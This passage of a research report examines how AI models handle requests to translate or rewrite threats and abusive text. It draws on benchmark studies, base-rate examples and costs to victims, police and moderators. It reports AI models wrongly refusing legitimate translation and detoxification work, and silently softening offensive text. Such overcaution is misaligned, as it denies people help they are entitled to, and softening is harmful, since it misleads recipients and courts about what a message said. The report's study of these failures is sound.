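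Their reasons for classing other tasks as benign aren't entirely consistent. They call it defensible to refuse an open-ended task, such as continuing a passage, because the output might restate harmful content, but a translation restates all of it. They also list ten refused translations as refusals of harmful prompts, although their definition of over-refusal is supposed to ignore content. Most of the texts behind the 36.7% figure were probably innocuous or only sounded dangerous, which would make them much milder than the ones Chu and colleagues used.

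The 2026 study also examines Llama's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a request. This activity shifted in much the same way across tasks when Llama refused a harmful request, but the shift depended on the task when it wrongly refused a harmless one. Internally, a wrongly refused translation still resembled other translations more than it resembled a refused request for help with a crime.

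The researchers calculated how well one common direction of change could summarise the shifts across tasks. In Llama, that direction captured 79.7% of the pattern for harmful requests and 46.9% for false refusals. The gap was much smaller in two other small models, at 4.3 points in Qwen2.5 7B and 6.2 points in Gemma 3 4B, so the contrast may be largely specific to Llama.

If the finding holds more widely, developers may have to correct false refusals one task at a time, for example by training models on translations of unpleasant texts. Such examples seem scarce. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from a large public safety-training dataset and found nothing resembling a translation request. Both groups therefore have reason to want more of this training data, one to make models refuse less often and the other to make them refuse more often.

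Incidental details, such as the target language, can also affect whether a model returns a translation. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic languages, reports that two older models sometimes returned nothing for ordinary test sentences, GPT-3.5 for 0.55% of them and PaLM 2 for 0.12%. One English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish, but a filter blocked the Czech translation.

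### Opposite scores for the same reply

Suppose a model receives 100 requests to translate explicit threats, translates 60 faithfully and refuses 40. Its harmful response rate is 60% under Chu and colleagues' rule, and its over-refusal rate is 40% under the 2026 definition from Maskey and colleagues. If the developer retrains it to refuse all 100, the harmful response rate falls to 0% and the over-refusal rate rises to 100%. As long as the model either translates faithfully or refuses, improving one rate worsens the other by the same amount.

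Neither score depends on who sent the requests. If ten of the 100 requests came from people who meant to frighten somebody, a model that translated everything would be wrong ten times, and a model that refused everything would be wrong 90 times. Chu and colleagues score the requests as though all 100 translations would do harm, while under the Macquarie group's 2026 definition all 100 users are entitled to their translations.

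Chu and colleagues have an argument for ignoring the user. Their main example is a guide to building a nuclear bomb, which would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. They also worry that a French translation of a text about ways to bully people could lead to bullying in French-speaking communities. In both examples the harm comes from spreading information, whereas a threat harms by frightening one person, who may be the user.

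Chu and colleagues add that over-rejection "does not occur" in their study, because their texts are too severe for anyone to process, even to explain or teach. This is hard to accept for threats, because detectives and frightened recipients most need to understand the most severe ones. Chu and colleagues also cite the IAPTI code as requiring translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, but the code's wording doesn't clearly require this.

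The Macquarie group's assumption suits a service for police interpreters or content moderators, but it fails when a user has explained a plan to frighten someone. The task is still translation, so under the 2026 definition a refusal would apparently be an error. The definition would work better if it applied only when nothing in the conversation suggested an abusive purpose.

Other researchers are divided in the same way. In an example from *Safety Tax* (2025), a model declines to translate a single swear word into Spanish, and the reply is labelled "Harmless". *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by a team at Meta, treats refusals to translate as lost coverage for content moderation. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), by Im, Yuan and Färber, counts refusals to remove the hatred from hateful text as false refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer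 Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit people's social media posts and discarded the cases where the models refused.

### Whether Llama's score shows good judgement

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score under Chu and colleagues' scoring, so Llama 3's zero for threats is hard to interpret. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 models with publicly downloadable weights refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones. On a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% and Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.80%. They complied with only 0.30% and 0.16%, respectively, of the toxic prompts in the same benchmark.

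Llama's resistance in Chu and colleagues' test may therefore be partly due to a general readiness to refuse. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation across the 21 models between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones, so a high refusal rate did not guarantee safety. Airavata, for example, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 11.70% of the toxic ones.

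The audit shows that a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, at least when the request itself contains enough information to tell them apart. But the prompts were mostly direct questions and requests, so Qwen2.5's good results don't show that it would handle a supplied threat well. Qwen2.5's successor, Qwen3, had the worst score for threats in Chu and colleagues' test.

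### Weaknesses in the source texts and prompts

Chu and colleagues used machine-written source texts, which doesn't seem to have distorted their results much. To check, they had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the online forum 4chan and kept the 184 that the filter still flagged after rewriting. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output on an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks for the original posts and 3.20 for the rewrites, and the other models' results were similarly close.

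The kind of text matters more. The source texts are long answers to harmful questions, and those labelled as threatening harassment average 392 tokens. A threat sent to somebody's phone may be a single sentence that refers to things only the sender and recipient know. The 4chan posts don't fill this gap, since people wrote them for an anonymous forum. The sentence about the daughter would probably not have got into the dataset, because the researchers used only texts that OpenAI's filter flagged.

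Using the same filter to select the texts and judge the replies creates another problem. The study includes texts that the filter flags as harmful, and the filter is likely to flag an accurate translation too, because the meaning is the same. The study then counts the accurate translation as a failure of the model, and would do so even if a police interpreter had submitted the text as evidence.

Neither group told the models anything about the user, the recipient or the purpose of the translation. Chu and colleagues' translation prompt is one sentence asking for traditional Chinese, and the Macquarie group's 2026 prompt asks for Hindi in the same way. The results therefore can't show whether a model would translate a threat for the person who received it but refuse someone planning to send it.

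Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ from theirs in tone, context and intent, and they warn against taking their absolute rates at face value. They still maintain that the weakness they found is real and systematic. Current models clearly do often process harmful source texts when the request gives no other context. But the experiment can't show whether this is a weakness, because that depends on the user and the experiment had no users.

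### Scoring only what the model adds

Machine translation research offers a way to avoid part of the dispute by checking whether a translation is more toxic than the original. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project covering 200 languages, looked for "added toxicity", meaning toxic words in a translation that the original did not contain. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) extends the idea by scoring both texts for toxicity and flagging the translation only if its score is higher by a large enough margin. The systems it tested reliably kept toxicity at about the same level as in the source.

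By this measure, a translation is wrong if it turns a vague warning into an explicit threat, but not if it translates a threat faithfully. This is close to what court interpreters' codes require, except that it doesn't penalise softening. Softening appears to be common. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), a paper on Singapore's colloquial English, reports that most translation models either sanitise toxic text or mistranslate the slang.

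Chu and colleagues could count a softened translation as a success if the filter no longer flagged it. For the mother, it could be worse than a refusal, because she might believe she had read the real message. OpenAI's Model Spec also treats softening as a mistake. According to a passage quoted in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), a model transforming a text should change only what the user asked it to change.

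Researchers could also score replies against a developer's own rules, but the rules may be too vague. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), several models judged whether replies complied with OpenAI's model spec. They disagreed about a user who wanted to rework a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust to make it relatable to friends. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the spec's transformation exception covered the request. Since the models disagreed about a family document even when the user explained the purpose, they are unlikely to agree about a threat submitted without explanation.

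### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test of models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are both about a year old. Chu and colleagues tested no Claude models, and the Macquarie group tested a 2024 version of Claude. OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec since GPT-5.2 came out, so the figure of 4.57 for GPT-5.2 is a poor guide to how ChatGPT handles threats today.

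## Whether a model can infer the purpose of a request

Purpose inference means judging from a request and its context what the user means to do with the output. It can't work when the request comes without context. If the sender, the mother, the police interpreter and the novelist each paste in the sentence about the daughter and type "translate into Spanish", the model receives identical text from all four. Its replies may vary a little because models choose words partly at random, but the variation won't depend on who is asking. A more intelligent model would have the same problem, because the text doesn't indicate the user's purpose.

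Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It multiplies the odds that a request comes from a sender by how many times more common the evidence is among senders' requests than among everyone else's. If senders make 2% of requests to translate threats, the starting odds are 2 to 98. A request with no other details looks the same whoever makes it, so the multiplier is one and the odds stay the same. A detail five times as common among senders' requests would raise the odds to 10 to 98, a probability of about 9%.

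*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) treats a request's harmfulness as depending jointly on its text, the user's intent and circumstances such as the target and the user's authorisation. A model sees only the text, which may include someone's account of the intent and circumstances. OpenAI's tests have the same limit. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses the prompt alone to label intent as benign, malicious or "dual-use" (apparently legitimate but open to misuse). The paper acknowledges that intent can be "relatively subjective" and that its classifier leans towards the harsher label. The bare sentence about the daughter would presumably be labelled dual-use, which is accurate but doesn't show whether the request came from the sender or the mother.

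### What context can add

The direction of a translation helps a model distinguish recipients of a message from senders when it can guess the user's own language, usually from the language of the instruction. Recipients mostly want a message translated into a language they read, while senders want their own words translated into someone else's language. The mother reads only Spanish, so she would probably write her request in Spanish. An instruction in English makes it less likely that she is the user, but this is weak evidence because the interpreter and the novelist would also write in English.

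The direction of translation can also mislead a model about who is harassing whom. If the mother replies in English to tell the sender to leave her family alone, she is translating an angry message out of her own language, just as a sender would. When he has her reply translated, he looks like a recipient. The scammers in OpenAI's "False Witness" case translated messages both to and from their victims.

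Users' explanations are much better evidence of a bad purpose than of a harmless one. Users often say who wrote a text. Someone who received a threat might write "My ex-husband sent me this", but so might someone who plans to send it, so the claim is only as reliable as the users who make it. Few people would falsely tell a model that they want to frighten a neighbour, unless they were writing fiction or testing the model.

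A request to make the message more frightening is probably the strongest signal of harmful intent short of a stated plan, because the mother and the interpreter have no use for that version. But a novelist, a screenwriter or someone who trains receptionists to handle threatening calls may well want a more frightening kidnapper. A request for a gentler version is harder to interpret, as with the angry father's draft to the coach.

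Earlier messages can change the meaning of an ordinary request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about signs of serious danger in one conversation that are used in later ones. A model writes the notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In tests that imitated high-risk situations, safe responses to cases about harming others increased by 16% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, they increased by 52% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so 52% could mean a rise from 50 safe responses in 100 to 76, or from 10 to 15.

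A woman who is being stalked may also spend weeks telling ChatGPT about threats, blocked numbers and how angry she is. A summary that confused who had threatened whom would make her look like the one making threats. OpenAI reports that the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy and made no meaningful difference to how much users liked everyday replies. Neither result measures how often the system mistakes a victim for an abuser. There is also often no history to use. In the Australian data described earlier, translation conversations averaged only 1.35 turns.

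The product a model is used in can also provide evidence of a request's purpose, though a general chat app provides almost none either way. Developers who build on a model usually give it standing instructions, and if these describe a police service for translating evidence, most users will be interpreters or detectives. The model can't verify that description. OpenAI notes that in applications built on its API, which connects other companies' software to its models, the model can't know whether any end user exists apart from the developer. Schwarz suggests that systems could use authenticated evidence of a user's role and authorisation. A verified police login would be one example, but a detective could still use the service to translate a message to a former wife.

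A company can also look for patterns across an account. Thirty messages in two weeks, all translated out of the user's language and addressed to the same woman, would be strong evidence of harassment even if each message was harmless alone. The number of threats is much weaker evidence without knowing who they are addressed to and whether the user is translating into or out of their own language. C.W., the musician in the *Counterman* case, received hundreds of messages. If she had needed them translated, her account would have contained as many translations as Billy Counterman's. A professional moderator's account might contain more than either. An abuser can also hide the pattern by spreading requests over several accounts, much as Counterman kept opening new ones on Facebook.

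Combining signals is risky because they often have a common cause. Suppose a novelist spends a week discussing a stalker's obsession with a woman, asks for the stalker's messages in Spanish, and then asks for them to be more frightening. If each of these three signals were five times as common among senders as among other users, multiplying them would raise the odds from 2:98 (2%) to 250:98 (72%). That calculation is valid only if the signals are independent, but here all three come from the plot of one book.

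### A worked example with base rates

Suppose a company builds an automatic judge that uses all the available context to flag requests that seem to come from senders. The following figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. Of 100,000 requests to transform threatening text, 2,000 come from senders. The judge correctly flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000.

The judge then flags 6,500 requests, 1,600 from senders and 4,900 from other people. Only about 25% of the flagged requests are abuse, although the judge classifies most requests of either kind correctly. It also misses 400 requests from senders.

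The result depends heavily on the base rate. The table changes the number of requests from senders and keeps the judge the same.

| Requests from senders, out of 100,000 | Senders' requests flagged | Other requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that are abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 4,990 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |

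No published evidence shows which row is right. Senders probably make up a larger share of the people who ask for rewording than of those who ask for translation, so a company could reasonably act on the judge's flags for rewording and ignore the same flags for translation. It would also have to consider how much harm each kind of error does.

A judge this accurate may be hard to build. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested classifiers that label texts under several written policies at once. OpenAI's internal classifier got every label right for 52.2% of the test texts, and the larger of its two publicly released models did so for 46.3%. Accuracy on any single policy must have been higher, because one wrong label counted as a failure. But these classifiers judge what a text contains and have the whole text, while a judge of purpose often lacks the information that would settle the question.

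The 80% and 5% rates also assume that most requests come with useful context. If none did, the judge could not tell senders from anyone else. To flag 80% of senders, it would also have to flag 80% of the mothers and interpreters, and the share of abuse among flagged requests would stay at 2%.

### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. The sender uses the sentence about the daughter when texting it to the mother, and the mother mentions it when she shows the text to a police officer. A system that can't tell use from mention will treat people who report abuse as abusers.

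In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell use from mention, using hateful and false statements paired with replies that challenged them. The replies often repeated a phrase from the original to reject it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake less often, at 7% and 8%, but overlooked far more of the statements that were hateful or false.

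These mistakes carried over into moderation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the replies were themselves hateful or false, it wrongly said yes for 16% of those whose mentions it had misread and 5% of the rest. It also made more errors on replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, misjudging 25% of them compared with 10% of those without. The researchers had expected this because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. A mother who puts quotation marks around a threat may therefore not make the model any less likely to misjudge her request.

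Gligorić and colleagues removed most of the errors by giving GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some worked examples, and telling it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly called hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these error rates are now mostly of historical interest. The distinction between using and mentioning words also helps less with translation than with replies to hate speech. A reply usually contains its own clues, such as a statement that the quoted claim is false. Anyone who asks for a translation is only mentioning the source text, even if they plan to send it as a threat. They use the threat later, when they send it. Recognising a mention would stop a model from reading the "I" in the text as the user's confession, but it wouldn't reveal what the user will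 do next.

### Same topic, different request

Schwarz tested a broader version of the same problem by examining whether a score read from a model's internal activity can separate harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic. Developers are interested in such scores because the scores take little compute and can flag harmful requests before the model replies.

To build the score, Schwarz recorded the activity of five open-weight models as they read 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then calculated the difference between the average activity for each set. A new request scores higher the more its activity leans towards the harmful average. Schwarz set each model's cut-off to catch about 95% of a separate group of harmful requests.

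On ordinary test data, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time, and the cut-offs wrongly blocked at most 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a standard test of false refusals.

Schwarz then tried 450 matched pairs of requests. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The two requests in a pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing, but one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work such as analysis or moderation. The table gives the ranges across models for the main set of 70 pairs.

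| How Schwarz built the score | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, from general examples | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Other classifiers, from the same general examples | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Methods fitted to a larger, hand-reviewed collection (three models) | 87–97% | 13–26% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the simplest score blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to recognise dangerous topics. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. But a harmless request on one topic often outscored a harmful request on another, so no single cut-off worked well.

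Even the best result in the top row would be unusable in the worked example. With Qwen 2.5 32B, the score caught 94% of harmful requests and blocked 69% of harmless ones. At those rates it would flag about 69,000 of the 100,000 requests, and less than 3% of those flagged would be abuse. Schwarz's pairs aren't a sample of real traffic and aren't specifically about threats, so this only illustrates how much the assumed 5% matters.

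Training on matched pairs worked much better. For the three models that Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on some of the pairs and tested on others had average error rates of 4% to 11%. The internal activity therefore does contain information about the distinction, and a developer could train on pairs in which a threat appears once in a victim's request and once in a sender's. After the same kind of training, a classifier that saw only the words of the requests had an error rate of 12%, so the wording evidently revealed much of the distinction.

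Schwarz labelled what each request asked for, not the user's hidden intent, which limits what the result means for bare translations. Someone who wants to analyse malicious software and someone who wants to deploy it will normally use different verbs, but the sender and the mother can both type "translate".

### Same task, stated purpose

Models might still do well when users state their purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. The tasks include transforming supplied text, and one of the seven areas of harm covers hate and harassment. A similar set for the sentence about the daughter might contain a request in which the mother explains that she received it, a request with no explanation, and a request in which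 the sender states a plan to frighten her.

The researchers tested 20 models. Staying safe on all three versions of a task was harder than you would expect from the average safety scores, because a model could handle the malicious version well and fail on the ambiguous one. Models were most consistent on harassment and physical harm, which is mildly encouraging for threats.

Wording that had nothing to do with purpose also affected the answers. Each set contained five phrasings of the same ambiguous request. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of sets, all five unsafely in 21%, and some safely and others unsafely in 25%. Two people with the same purpose could therefore get different treatment because they phrased the request differently.

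A model can answer unsafely even when it is able to recognise the risk. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had originally given unsafe details. For a model like that, getting better at inferring purpose would fix only part of the problem. The safety check in Chu and colleagues' experiment also improved behaviour by making models apply a judgement they could already make.

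GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, which introduces some error. On a four-point scale of harm, the grader's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points for ambiguous prompts but only about 0.2 for the others. The human raters also disagreed most about the ambiguous prompts, so even a better grader would have some difficulty with them.

For threats, a more important limit is that the malicious prompts reveal a malicious purpose. The benchmark tests whether models respond properly to what users disclose, and a sender who discloses nothing would count as an ambiguous case.

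### Whether the model should ask

Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which the company has since revised, a model that is unsure of a request's purpose should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" for the purpose of deciding whether to help. In one example, a user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb, and OpenAI marks it as a violation to ask whether they intend to build it.

The best evidence for asking the user comes from *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 398 requests that sounded harmful and gave each one an innocent purpose. In one, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media is taking a marketing course. The researchers listed the harmless information each user needed, about 18 items on average, and counted how many of those items each of 14 models supplied.

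The models supplied 11% to 38% of what users needed when given only the request, and 25% to 72% when users stated their purpose at the start. The researchers also simulated longer conversations in which some users explained themselves after the first reply, while others only complained or rephrased the request. The table shows the results for three of the models. The harm score rates the worst reply in a conversation from 1 to 5, and Zheng and colleagues treat 4 or more as harmful.

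| Model | Needs met by first reply | Needs met after complaints or rephrasing | Needs met after an explanation | Harm score: first reply | Harm score: after complaints or rephrasing | Harm score: after an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 43% | 65% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 29% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

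An explanation clearly helped honest users more than persistence did, but it also made the models less careful. Harm scores rose partly because a longer conversation has more chances to contain a bad reply, but conversations with an explanation also scored higher than those without one.

All the simulated users had innocent purposes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people lie. If the model asked a sender about the sentence, the sender could claim to have received it, and the question itself would suggest that answer. The model still wouldn't know the purpose of the request, because the sender and the mother can give identical answers.

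Even so, some senders might tell the truth. People do reveal damaging things to chatbots. The user behind "Cyber special operations", for example, asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign. Suppose the judge in the worked example asks all 6,500 flagged users what the output is for, and the model refuses only those who admit to a bad purpose. If one sender in ten admits it and everyone else gives an innocent explanation, the model refuses 160 requests from senders and fulfils the other 1,440. It also fulfils all 4,900 innocent requests after the question. Refusing every flagged request would have stopped all 1,600 requests from senders, but also the 4,900 innocent ones.

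Asking about a request's purpose can cause problems for honest users too. The mother may not want to tell a technology company that someone is threatening her family, and being asked why she wants a translation could feel like an accusation. In an automated system that translates thousands of police documents overnight, there may be nobody to answer.

Whether a model should ask about a request's purpose depends largely on what it would otherwise do. If it would comply, which is OpenAI's default when intent is unclear, a question can stop the occasional sender who admits wanting to threaten someone, but it delays everyone else and gives the model new opportunities to refuse innocent people. Zheng and colleagues started with models that withheld most of what users needed, so an explanation could help a lot. OpenAI's default therefore makes sense for a bare request to translate a threat, but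 it is harder to defend for a request to make a threat more frightening, because a model may well refuse that outright and a question would at least give a novelist a chance to explain.

The rule also allows questions that help with the task. A model translating into Spanish can reasonably ask how the writer knows the reader so that it can choose between the formal and familiar "your". If the user replies that the reader is an ex-girlfriend who has blocked him and needs a scare, he has revealed his purpose without being asked for it, and OpenAI's rule on illicit intent requires the model to refuse.

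## What wrongful refusals cost and who bears the cost

The harm from a wrongful refusal ranges from a minute's delay to a missed warning. Most people with a legitimate reason to translate a threat are dealing with one that someone has received, so refusals meant to stop senders largely affect recipients and the people helping them.

### Who needs abusive text transformed

The mother in the running example has the most urgent need, since she has to decide whether her daughter should go to school tomorrow. If a model refuses, she can try a free translation app or find a friend who reads English. She might also ask her daughter, who would then read a threat about herself.

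Police need to understand a threat before they can judge how fast to act. They can hire interpreters, and a court will probably still want a human translation for the trial. A model is more useful earlier, when a detective has 2,000 messages from a seized phone and needs to choose 50 to send to a translator. Detectives comparing two sets of messages, as they did in the Zhou case, also need a translation if the languages differ.

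Threats on a client's phone may be an asylum lawyer's best evidence that going home would be dangerous, and the tribunal has to be able to read them. A legal charity with no translation budget loses more from a refusal than a police force does. Subtitlers and journalists mostly lose time and money. *MultiSlav* examined every sentence that the two older models had left blank and found subjects such as manslaughter, drugs and explosives, which newspapers routinely cover. It suggests considering these omissions when choosing a model to translate news articles.

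Two of these needs, content moderation and safety research, are well documented because the people who have them publish research. *Translate, then Detect*, by a team at Meta, covers content moderation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* comes from researchers at a Singapore university and the government's technology agency who wanted a collection of harmful Singlish posts translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, for use in moderation and in testing AI models. A translation that removed the insults would have been useless to them.

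### Refusals in content moderation

Platforms receive posts in far more languages than they have good toxicity classifiers for. They can translate each post into English and run an English classifier on the result. *Translate, then Detect* found that when no classifier trained on similar posts was available, this worked better in 13 of 16 languages than classifying the original text. If the translator refuses abusive posts, the method fails on the posts moderators most need to check.

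The Meta team compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with ordinary safety training, with a copy they had trained further on translations. The copy refused less often in all 17 languages tested. The team then had people check small samples of the original model's apparent refusals in five languages. The table shows how many of these were real refusals, and how well the best classifier not trained on similar posts separated toxic posts from harmless ones, with and without translation. For the classifier, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

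| Language | Score on original text | Score after translation | Apparent refusals that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 | 75% |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | 40% |

The copy produced a valid translation of every sampled post in all five languages. The Ukrainian figure of 70% may be a misprint, because the team writes elsewhere that its refusal detector made no mistakes in Ukrainian. Refusals hurt platforms most in languages like Ukrainian, where translation helps a lot. Translation helps much less in German if a platform can use a classifier trained on similar posts, since that classifier scored 0.81 without it. In Levantine Arabic, platforms could do slightly better by classifying the original posts instead of translations.

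When a model trained to refuse less translated posts for moderation, toxic posts became easier to detect in 11 of 17 languages, mostly ones with plenty of text online. Detection got worse in some languages with less text online.

A refusal can also go unnoticed in an automated system. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) ran several common bias and toxicity measures on 154 confirmed refusals. One measure, the English classifier toxic-bert, flagged none of them. If a platform's software sends toxic-bert a refusal in place of the translated post, the abusive post will probably go unflagged. The Meta team, which also used toxic-bert, avoided this problem by detecting refusals with a separate program.

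### Refusals to remove hatred from a text

Some refusals protect nobody, such as refusals to remove the hatred from a post, where the output should be less harmful than what the user already has. Im and colleagues asked nine models to do this with hateful English posts while keeping the rest of the meaning. Refusal rates varied with the model and the set of posts. The highest was 32.5%, for Mixtral on a collection in which many posts name a social group, and the lowest was 2.7%, for Qwen3 30B on a different collection.

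These rates include replies that did the rewriting but added a lecture, so some users would have got what they wanted. The automatic judge that labelled the replies agreed with human annotators on 87% of a sample of 200.

The target of the hatred affected the refusal rate. The researchers divided each subject's share of the refused posts by its share of all the posts, so a ratio above 1 means that models refused posts on that subject more often than average.

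| Subject of the post | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Race and ethnicity | 1.16 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

A charity cleaning up abuse aimed at migrants would therefore probably meet more refusals than one cleaning up abuse aimed at women.

Models also tended to refuse the more toxic posts. The overall meaning of a post mattered more than swear words, which appeared in only about 20% of the refused posts in the collection with the highest refusal rates. Length and grammar made little difference. The study did not test threats, but if models treat them the same way, people who need help with the worst messages will get the least help.

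In a smaller test with five models and five other languages, refusals were most common in Spanish, where Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the posts. Each language's posts came from a different collection, so the Spanish ones may have been harsher. Most of the models in the study are also small or old.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Researchers first measured false refusals with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). XSTest, published in 2024, is a small set of such questions, and OR-Bench, from the same year, is a much larger one. Some leaderboards of AI models still use them. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, September 2026) reported results for 24 models on newly written questions of this kind. A model's rank on XSTest barely predicted its rank on the new questions, although its rank on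 OR-Bench still predicted it reasonably well.

The table shows some of their results, together with the share of harmful prompts that each model handled safely.

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.0% | 55.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.6% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 69.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7.2% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.1% | 99.1% |
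| Claude 3.5 | 32.2% | 99.3% |

Across all 24 models, those that handled more harmful prompts safely also tended to refuse more harmless questions. Al Hasan and Biswas had found almost no such relationship among their 21 models. Even among the 24, the trade-off wasn't fixed, since Claude 4.5 was nearly as safe as Claude 3.5 but refused a tenth as many harmless questions.

Refusal rates also varied by subject, averaging 16.3% across the models for questions about hate and discrimination, 13.3% for sensitive history and politics, and 3.3% for illegal activities. People who work with abusive text are asking about hate and discrimination, the subject that models refuse most.

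These rates are probably higher than users meet in practice, because Deniz and colleagues selected questions on which models disagree. Anthropic's own tests produced much lower rates. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that its newer Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of any recent model. It also says that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused such requests, but gave undesirable replies to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

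A low average refusal rate across all sensitive topics, such as 0.23%, can hide a field in which refusals are routine. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models identical prompts about biological research. Some refused fewer than 1% of them, while Kimi K2.6 refused about 95%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written to be plainly legitimate, so a biologist using one of them could often be refused help with legitimate work.

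None of these figures measures how often a current model refuses to translate a threat. The closest evidence is still from Maskey and colleagues, who recorded 18 refusals in 49 translations, but they used an older model and probably much milder texts.

### Softened translations

After a refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. If a model translates a threat but makes it milder, the mother may decide there is nothing to worry about, and a court may read a message the sender never wrote. If the model translated the sentence about her daughter into the Spanish equivalent of "I'm familiar with your daughter's school", she might take it for small talk from another parent.

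The clearest measurement of softening comes from *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o mini paraphrased 23,347 English sentences three times each. The researchers collected the sentences by searching for slang and slurs, and gave the model no instruction about tone. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, about one in 300. Ten linguists then rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which.

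| Original sentence | Paraphrase in the same category | Paraphrase in a milder category |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 37.9% | 58.9% |
| Taboo (obscene or highly offensive) | 15.6% | 84.4% |

This model rarely refused, but it toned down most of the offensive sentences, so a developer who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that it almost always did the job. Some of the movement between categories must come from disagreement among the linguists, but disagreement alone would have made sentences harsher about as often as milder, and the shift was overwhelmingly towards milder language.

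Automatic checks may miss this. When Ferrara and colleagues asked six open models to rate the same sentences, several tended to put an original and its paraphrase in the same category.

Translation gives a model less freedom than paraphrase, and the evidence on it is more mixed. In the Singapore study, people rated 200 translations by GPT-4o mini from 1 to 5 for how well they conveyed the meaning and tone of the original. The averages were 4.09 for Malay, 3.83 for Chinese and 2.49 for Tamil. Raters described many of the Tamil versions as flat or overly sanitised, with softened insults and polite substitutes, even when the meaning was right. Only two people rated the Tamil, and both marked harshly. Reference translations chosen or written by people also scored lowest in Tamil, at 3.30, so part of the problem is probably that Singlish slang has few Tamil equivalents.

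People also soften harmful language when they translate. The volunteers who helped write the Singapore reference translations came from public-sector organisations, and the researchers thought the volunteers' discomfort with such language had made their versions more restrained. A court interpreter who did this would break the professional codes. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) lists "censor" and "omit" among the things a translator can do with slang and profanity in social media posts. Its researchers added both because they expected machines to do them, and neither appears in the guidelines they had collected for human translators.

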